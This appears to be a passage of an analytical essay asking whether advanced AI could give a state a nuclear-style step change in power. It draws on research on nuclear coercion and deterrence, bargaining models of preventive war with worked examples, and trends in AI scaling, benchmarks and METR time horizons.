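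Another reader defended Christiano by arguing that the stockpile was small because the United States had stopped preparing for a major war. With continued wartime production, the reader argued, it would have had more bombs and aircraft, and it needed only to make the Soviet government give in, not to destroy the country. The stockpile's growth from 32 bombs to 235 in two years gives this argument some support, and Weapons and Warfare adds that tests in 1948 had shown it could grow quite quickly. But the same figures mean that for most of the monopoly, the United States had a tested weapon without the force needed to defeat its main rival.

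Even if Christiano is right about the four years, the value of the American lead may be weak evidence that nuclear weapons were unusual. A commenter argued that a side with four extra years of progress in fighters, tanks or code-breaking would also have won the Second World War. Another noted that a new bomb has to be built in factories, whereas people can copy finished software almost at once. That would shorten the delay between inventing an AI and using it, though running many copies of a large model still takes many chips.

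The bomb was a full step change against Japan because Japan had no time to respond. The Soviet Union had four years and built its own bomb in that time.

### What possession does for threats

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop a state from acting, from compellence, which aims to make it do something it otherwise would not. In a Stimson Center paper, *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that the two need different weapons and different levels of resolve. A bomb may therefore make a state safer without helping it get what it wants from other states.

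Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, tested compellence with 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001, each combining a demand to change the status quo with a threat of force. States sometimes made a demand together, so the threats yield 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

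Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% for all other pairs. After adjusting for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes, past conflict and displays of military force, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29% chance of success for nuclear challengers and 41% for non-nuclear ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither larger arsenals nor looser definitions of success changed the result.

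The failures include Britain's demand that Egypt reopen the Suez Canal in 1956 and American demands that Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such demands fail partly because a bomb can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact, and because few demands matter enough to the country making them to justify the backlash from a nuclear attack.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a result more favourable to nuclear weapons. Across 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises, Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, because it had less to lose in a nuclear war and would therefore run greater risks. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that the stronger and weaker sides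 in Kroenig's raw data had won at similar rates. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under reasonable changes in coding and statistical method.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also object to the crisis database behind Kroenig's study because about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. For example, it records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. In any case, Kroenig compares only states that already had nuclear weapons, so his study can't show what a first bomb adds.

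Beardsley and Asal examined 79 pairs of states in 36 crises involving at least one nuclear power. They found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, an advantage that shrank or vanished when both sides had the bomb. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that none of these statistical studies isolates nuclear threats. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with an open or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

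Downes and Glaser argue that the record is mixed because some targets saw the threat coming and others did not. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can avoid a confrontation it isn't willing to see through, so governments that stay in one tend to be determined. Japan had no such choice because it did not know the bomb existed. On this account, a first bomb is most useful for coercion when it comes as a surprise, and a state that develops one slowly and openly gives its rivals time to adjust.

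### What possession does for deterrence

Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. *What Does it Take to Deter?* (Narang 2013) tested a similar assumption by comparing nuclear powers other than the two superpowers. Narang classified each state by its posture, meaning its forces and its plans for using them, rather than only by whether it had the bomb. *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, Shaw's review of Narang's later book, describes three postures. A state with a catalytic posture uses its arsenal to draw in a powerful protector. One with an assured retaliation posture promises to answer a nuclear attack, and one with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack.

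Only asymmetric escalation, a posture built for early nuclear use, reduced armed conflict. Small arsenals did little to deter attacks, and states that relied on assured retaliation still faced intense conventional fighting. This is strong evidence against treating all nuclear states alike, but it rests on few countries. The book's case studies cover Pakistan, India, China, France, Israel and South Africa. Shaw also warns that asymmetric escalation raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, a risk that data on past wars can't measure.

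Another cross-national study, whose abstract was published by the Rising Powers Initiative, offers better evidence for a threshold. It found that the closer a state came to a bomb, the more likely others were to attack it. Once the state had a bomb, the risk fell sharply, but only to about the level of states that had never tried to build one, or somewhat above it. So the bomb mainly ended a danger that the attempt to build it had created. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit the finding that the risk rises as a state gets closer to a bomb.

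### What so few nuclear states can show

Ten states have had nuclear weapons, and they were unusual before they built them. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, raised the problem that ambitious states and those in dangerous regions are more likely to build a bomb. Such states may also get into more disputes whether or not they have one. Avey cites a count of sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had the bomb. Since there are far more pairs of non-nuclear states, wars were more frequent per pair when one side had the bomb. That could be because nuclear weapons cause wars or because powerful states fight more often.

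The success rate of threats is also hard to interpret because it doesn't reflect how much each state demanded. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. The strong states gain three times as much with the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for part of this problem. Nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51% against 72%), and a model that accounted for states choosing when to threaten gave similar results. Neither check measures how much each challenger demanded.

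The samples are also small. If the 49 pairs with a nuclear challenger were independent, a 20% success rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 34%, which includes the 32% for non-nuclear challengers. The pairs aren't fully independent, since Britain, France and the United States each count separately for the same failed threat to Serbia in 1998. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann report much the same results when they keep only the main challenger. For Downes and Glaser's three successes in ten, the same calculation gives a range of about 11% to 60%. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings in this field partly to differences between the crises, which make the results sensitive to the cases and coding a researcher chooses.

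The data are evidence against a large, general gain in coercive power. If having the bomb doubled the success rate of ordinary threats, from 32% to 64%, about 31 of the 49 should have worked, but only ten did. An effect that large could have been masked only if nuclear states made much harder demands. The data are much weaker evidence on whether a bomb protects its owner from invasion, because lists of threats and wars leave out attacks that governments considered and abandoned.

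## Formal models: when gradual growth has the effect of a step

Japan had no time to respond to the first atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had four years. Political scientists can make this difference precise with bargaining models. They developed the models to explain why wars happen, but the models also show when one state's power grows too fast for a rival to accept.

### Why a declining state might attack

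War is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. Two governments that agree on who would probably win could divide what is in dispute according to those odds and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to do this. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

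The second reason is the commitment problem, which is worst when one state is gaining on another. Both states would like a credible promise that the rising state won't use its future strength to demand more. But nobody can enforce such a promise, and both know that the rising state will have a strong incentive to break it. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good.

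Fearon points out that a declining state may go to war without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. On his reading, the United States, which did not fear an Iraqi invasion, fought Iraq in 1991 to stop it from controlling enough oil to have leverage over countries that depended on that oil.

The historical evidence for this kind of war is disputed. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that they wanted a war to stop it, although they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fearon thinks they accepted a serious risk of war but seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. In his view, fear of decline made war more likely but was not enough to cause it.

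### The condition for war

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. They discount the future by a factor d, so next period's prize is worth d today and an endless series of prizes is worth 1/(1 − d). If they fight now, the declining state wins with probability p. From the next period on, its chance of winning is p − D. The winner of a war takes all the prizes from then on. Fighting causes a one-time loss of c1 for the declining state and c2 for the rising state.

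If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

p/(1 − d) − c1.

The most generous peaceful deal gives it the whole of this period's prize. The rising state can't credibly promise as much for later, because from the next period it will refuse anything worth less to it than a war, which would then bring it (1 − p + D)/(1 − d) − c2. The declining state can have whatever is left. Peace is therefore worth at most

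1 + d[(p − D)/(1 − d) + c2].

War beats every peaceful deal when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

dD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + c1 + d × c2.

The left side is the value of the power the declining state is about to lose. The right side is the most the state can receive under peace to make up for that loss. This is the part of today's prize that it could not have expected to win by fighting, plus the costs of war that the two sides avoid.

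*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general version of this condition. Bargaining breaks down when what one state could secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the total saving from not fighting. Entering the payoffs above into Powell's inequality gives the same condition.

For example, let d be 0.9, p be 0.6 and both costs be 1. The series of prizes is worth 10, and attacking now is worth 5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall by 0.5 in one period, the left side of the condition is 4.5 and the right side is 2.3. The best peaceful deal is worth 2.8 to the declining state, so it attacks. If its chance will fall by 0.1, the left side is 0.9 and a peaceful deal can be worth as much as 6.4, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent an attack.

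The result assumes that both governments know the odds and agree on them, care only about average outcomes, and expect a war to settle the matter for good. The rising state can hand over today's prize but can't borrow against later ones. The condition also assumes that the rising state will be as generous as it can be. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands and never leaves its rival with more than a war would bring. With the same numbers, even the fall of 0.1 then leads to war, because peace is worth 4.6 to the rival and fighting is worth 5. The smallest fall that causes a war is about 0.26 with the most generous rising state and about 0.06 with Fearon's.

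The result also depends on how a model treats the damage from war. If war causes a fixed, one-time loss, states that care more about the distant future are more willing to fight, because the loss happens once and the gains last for ever. Powell mostly assumes instead that war destroys a fraction of everything the states are fighting over. If that fraction is w and both states are very patient, the declining state fights when D is greater than w/(1 − w). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, D must be more than about 0.11. If it would destroy half, D would have to be more than 1, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

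That limit is relevant to an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which uses Fearon's two explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The essay emphasizes the commitment problem more than hidden information. Its argument is strongest if a rival could stop the leading state with a limited attack. If the attack would probably lead to a large nuclear war, the rival in the model has much less reason to fight, however fast it is falling behind.

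### How long the fall takes

Dividing a large shift in power into small ones does not always make it safe. Suppose again that the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 0.6 to 0.1, but in equal steps over several periods. The rising state can hand over the whole prize in each period, and once the shift is complete it can still promise slightly more than the declining state could win by force.

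| Periods the fall takes | Fall in each period | Value of attacking now | Best peaceful deal | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 2.8 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 3.5 | No |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5 | 4.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.125 | 5 | 4.8 | No |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 5.3 | Yes |

Only the first of these shifts meets the one-period condition. In the next three, each fall looks small enough for the rising state to compensate for, but together the falls leave the declining state with too little to prefer a deal to fighting. A deal becomes possible when the shift is spread over five periods. The rising state could give up the whole prize for those five periods and about 15% of it from then on, and neither side would do better by fighting at any point.

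The model in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) allows power to shift over any number of periods and also implies that fairly slow but persistent shifts can cause war. A government that checks only whether next year's change is tolerable may miss this risk.

A step change therefore depends on how much power shifts before rivals can respond, not on whether the curve has a break in it. Even if the fall of 0.5 were perfectly smooth within its one period, the declining state would still attack, because the rising state would have time to hand over only one prize by the end of that period. A sudden jump of 0.1 is a break in the curve, but it would not cause a war if the rising state were generous.

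In the model, the only response is a payment. Real governments can also build the same weapon, find allies or sabotage the leader's project, all of which take time. AI capability could therefore rise continuously and still produce a step change if it crossed the important range before rivals could do any of these. Growth models can be used to study whether automated research could make AI improve that quickly.

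Fearon mentions that a rising state could avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that had gained territory sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make gains too. This works only if the state can reliably share or give up the source of its power. It can do that with territory and perhaps with computer chips, but it can't easily give up an idea for a better algorithm.

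War can also become attractive without any shift in power. Powell shows that when two very patient states must spend heavily on arms to deter each other, at least one of them would rather fight if war would destroy less than the two together spend on arms. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A long and expensive AI race could in principle create the same temptation without any threshold.

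### Shifts that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each government knows exactly how fast the other is rising. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop this assumption. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons rather than from general economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of an attack deters the state from investing. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

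The worked example shows how little evidence a state might need before attacking. Suppose that in normal times the two states share the savings from peace equally, so the state with a 0.6 chance of winning gets 0.6 of the prize in each period. Peace is then worth 6 to it in total, and attacking is worth 5. If its rival has a secret programme that will cut its chance of winning to 0.1 by the next period, peace is worth only 1.5. It therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above about 22%. This calculation is simpler than Debs and Monteiro's, and it ignores the option of waiting for better intelligence. But a state that attacked on a one-in-four suspicion would hit a rival with no programme three times out of four. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

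Debs and Monteiro's result gives inspectors a purpose even when no single event marks a threshold. Inspectors can prevent some wars by showing that a state is not about to make a large gain, or that it would be caught if it tried. For AI, they would have to look at whatever produces the gain, which could be a large new computing cluster or a change in method that doesn't alter the buildings or their electricity use.

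### Smooth inputs and sharp outcomes

The bargaining models assume the shift in power and don't explain how steady technical progress could move a state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1. One way is through tasks in which every step has to succeed.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and the project fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds half the time, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

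| Chance of success at each step | Whole project, one try per step | Whole project, up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Less than 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% |

As the success rate of each step improves steadily, the share of projects that are finished stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. Letting people repeat a failed step makes the rise come earlier but doesn't remove it. The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If one underlying skill decides them all, a person who manages the first step will probably manage the rest, and the project's success rate rises more in line with that of each step.

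The steps in real projects also improve at different times, and then the worst one holds everything back. A state with a good bomb design and trained crews still has no bomb if it lacks plutonium. If it gets plutonium last, all its earlier work becomes useful at once, although nothing unusual has happened to the other parts. The same could be true of an AI system that does nine-tenths of a job well and needs people for the rest. Improving the parts it already does well adds little, but automating the remaining tenth may change a great deal.

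Steady growth can also produce a sudden change in outcome when an attacker has to overcome a defence. Suppose a country has 50 interceptors, each of which reliably destroys one missile. An enemy that starts with no missiles and adds ten a year can land none in the first five years but ten in the sixth, even though its production hasn't changed. If the defender also adds ten interceptors a year, the attacker never gets through, so the threshold can't be found by studying only one side's weapons.

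Long campaigns magnify small advantages in a similar way. Suppose two sides fight 101 separate engagements, and the side that wins most of them wins the campaign. A side with a 45% chance in each engagement wins the campaign about 16% of the time. Raising its chance in each engagement to 55% raises its chance of winning the campaign to about 84%. The change would be less steep if luck affected all the engagements together, as with bad weather or a broken code.

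Neither mechanism produces a step change unless it works quickly. If the success rate of each step in the ten-step project took twenty years to rise from 80% to 95%, rivals would have time to prepare, even though the project's chance of success had risen more than fivefold. But the arithmetic shows that rivals who watch only the inputs could have much less warning than they expect. They could also overestimate how far ahead a state is, since rapid progress on most parts of a task may give the state nothing it can use.

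### Lines that people agree to see

A limit can also hold at a point where neither physics nor arithmetic requires one. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then announcing that it will stop the invaders further east. Nobody would believe the announcement. But if the United States had to choose a line, Schelling thinks the Mississippi would be slightly less implausible than any other between the river and the continental divide, because both sides could at least pick it out on a map.

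One of the bargaining games in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) illustrates why such a line might hold. Two players must divide a hundred objects by naming exactly the same division, each without knowing the other's final choice. If one has already proposed a particular list of eighty objects for himself, the other may have to accept it, because it is the only proposal they both know and they have almost no chance of matching on any other. Even a poor proposal can therefore succeed, which gives an advantage to whoever suggests a line first.

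The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is the most important example. The smallest nuclear weapons are not much more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so a government that cared only about explosive force would have no reason to stop at that line. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon of any size in war since Nagasaki. Everybody can understand and check a rule against all nuclear weapons, but if the rule allowed small ones, states would argue about how small they had to be.

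The usual way to get around a red line is to cross it a little at a time. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who boasted in the late 1940s of having cut off his rivals' supporters like slices of salami. Maass also quotes Schelling's description of an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and continues by degrees that nobody notices. According to Maass, the method appeals to states most when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains, and each gain is easy to take.

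Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which both sides know this is happening. Two states divide a territory, and the more of it a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war for the rest. As long as that chance rises smoothly, they never fight. In each round the challenger demands just enough to leave the defender indifferent between fighting and giving way, and the defender gives way.

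The challenger can take the territory in very small steps. Suppose its chance of winning a war equals the share of the territory it holds, with the same costs and discounting as in the earlier example. It can then take another hundredth of the territory each round without provoking a war. If it starts with half, it has nine-tenths after forty rounds. By then a war would cost the defender as much as it could expect to win, so the challenger takes the rest, also without a war.

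The outcome changes if the territory contains something like a mountain pass, whose loss would sharply reduce the defender's chances. Powell shows that war then becomes possible at the pass, because the challenger can't take it in pieces too small to fight over. A line set by convention can have the same effect on flat ground. If both sides believe that a defender who yields at the line will yield everywhere, the defender would lose much more than a strip of land by letting the challenger cross, so the threat to fight becomes credible.

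The dispute over Berlin tested this. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes how the Soviet Union might have absorbed West Berlin step by step without ever appearing to invade it. Troops would arrive to calm a border incident, East Germany would close the access routes in the name of its sovereignty, and the East Germans would then offer to supply the hungry city themselves. In fact the communist side went as far as building the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the United States did not use force to stop it. Schelling thinks this hurt the Americans somewhat, because people had expected them to act and they had to argue afterwards that nobody had taken anything that was rightfully theirs. The communist side made this gain where the American commitment was unclear, but it did not take West Berlin, whose boundary both sides had long recognised.

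Netanyahu's red line for Iran was less effective. Obama had drawn a different one, so even the two allies did not agree on a limit, and Israel held back when Iran enriched uranium beyond 20%. A government could set its limit at many enrichment levels between natural uranium and weapons grade, and none stands out the way the line against using nuclear weapons does in war. A limit on computing power or test scores in AI would start with the same weakness, because one party would have chosen it from a scale with many other numbers just above it.

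Defending a line against small steps can also be dangerous. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that the Winter War, which both governments had wanted to avoid, may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise to stop there.

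## Benchmark and training data: how smooth AI progress has been

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI capability rises gradually over many training runs. Researchers can check this by measuring the errors models make when predicting unfamiliar text and the scores finished models get on benchmark tests. Prediction error fell smoothly for years, but it has recently started to fall much faster at OpenAI. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret because the scoring method can create or hide a jump.

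### Scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are. Developers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 in natural logarithms. Perplexity expresses the same uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, in this case 8.

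Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers add computation, data or adjustable numbers. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times as much computation, used well, cut the loss by about 11%, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the one before. A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach about 2.67 with ten times the computation and about 2.38 with a hundred times.

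Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They added a minimum loss to account for the part of text that no model could predict, and showed that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models. The laws were good enough to plan with, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

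The critics were right about loss for a long time. But loss averages a huge number of predictions, most of them about ordinary words, so it doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) found jumps in performance on specific tasks. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero in the smaller versions, then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

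Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of this came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden rise became gradual. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

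The effect comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. If a task has 50 independent steps, a model has the same probability of getting each one right, and it can't repair mistakes, then its chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy at each step | Success on the 50-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
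| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps |

When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding about three times in five. The last column grows more regularly, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. Steady progress in reducing errors can therefore look like a sudden jump on a single task and like exponential growth in task length across many tasks.

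Schaeffer and colleagues explained where many jumps come from, but those jumps can still matter. Someone who needs a working computer program gets little from one that is 90% correct, so the strict score may be the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat.

Later work supported a position between those of the two papers. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, even with gradual scoring, so the scoring method can't explain those cases. Schaeffer and a larger group (2024) then asked why test scores remain hard to forecast. They found that multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability a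 model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, which is much harder to predict from the size of a training run than the model's general accuracy. Inspectors who knew a future model's loss could still be surprised by what it could do.

### Time horizons

A trend line can jump to a new height and continue at its old slope, or it can bend, changing slope without a sudden change in height. People often mistake fast, steady growth for a jump or a bend, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two.

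The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve for each model:

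chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. The chance of success can also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

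In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how quickly horizons were doubling. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

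In both columns, growth speeds up, from a doubling about every seven months to one every three or four. But the newer tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

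The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. In March, METR (2026) examined the sources of error, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, as the main example. Excluding tasks published online lowered this to about seven hours, apparently because the model did very well on a handful of them. The choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. By May, it was warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

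Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR's analyst treated Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the model's occasional failures on these easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

These problems affect the doubling time less, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which could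 change the slope. This possible bias remains untested.

Even people who accept the trend have trouble forecasting with it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026, made when the record was about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just two and a half months after the previous record-holder. This did not clearly break the trend, because a doubling time of 89 days predicts almost a doubling in that period, and the estimate for each model was highly uncertain.

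### A bend in 2024, and perhaps another

The pattern in METR's chart could be peculiar to METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, tested this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) with four measures of progress: METR's horizons; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to only the early data, checked its predictions against the following months, and repeated this as more models came out.

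Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch had put METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise rate of growth.

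WeirdML scores rose steadily without accelerating. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't been training models for. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier scores, too few to detect an acceleration reliably. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Progress may have been slower in work that can't be checked automatically.

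The overall trend also hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 bend was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models stayed on their old slope until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, a similar increase to OpenAI's. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the frontier appeared to speed up twice because they did so at different times and the lead changed hands.

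METR explains the recent part of this differently. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably responsible for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that it also fit a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Because the graph has so few models, people can disagree about whether it shows a bend or a jump followed by a smaller bend.

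Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, looks much more abrupt, but steady improvement could also explain it. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, steady improvement usually produces an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. If the odds of solving a problem had grown at a constant rate over those 14 months, the score would have risen from 10% to 90% in about nine of them. The first and last scores alone can't show whether that happened.

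### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models, because competitors could use it to judge their progress. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka 2026) treats it as rare evidence from inside a leading company that the first stage of training was still producing gains.

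*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures OpenAI produced for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the one before, so a faster fall needs an explanation.

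The change from OpenAI's old trend line to its new one is the steepest bend in any of these datasets. AI Impacts calculated that the first atomic bombs represented 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the same method, one year on OpenAI's new line equals about seven years on the old one. This comparison depends on only a few months of models, because the steeper line had existed for less than a year.

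gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up this stage of training for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If OpenAI solved its problems and applied all the delayed improvements together, with computing power to spare, loss would drop quickly for a while without any lasting change in the rate of progress. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as a certainty. It predicts that the line will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, which later models can test.

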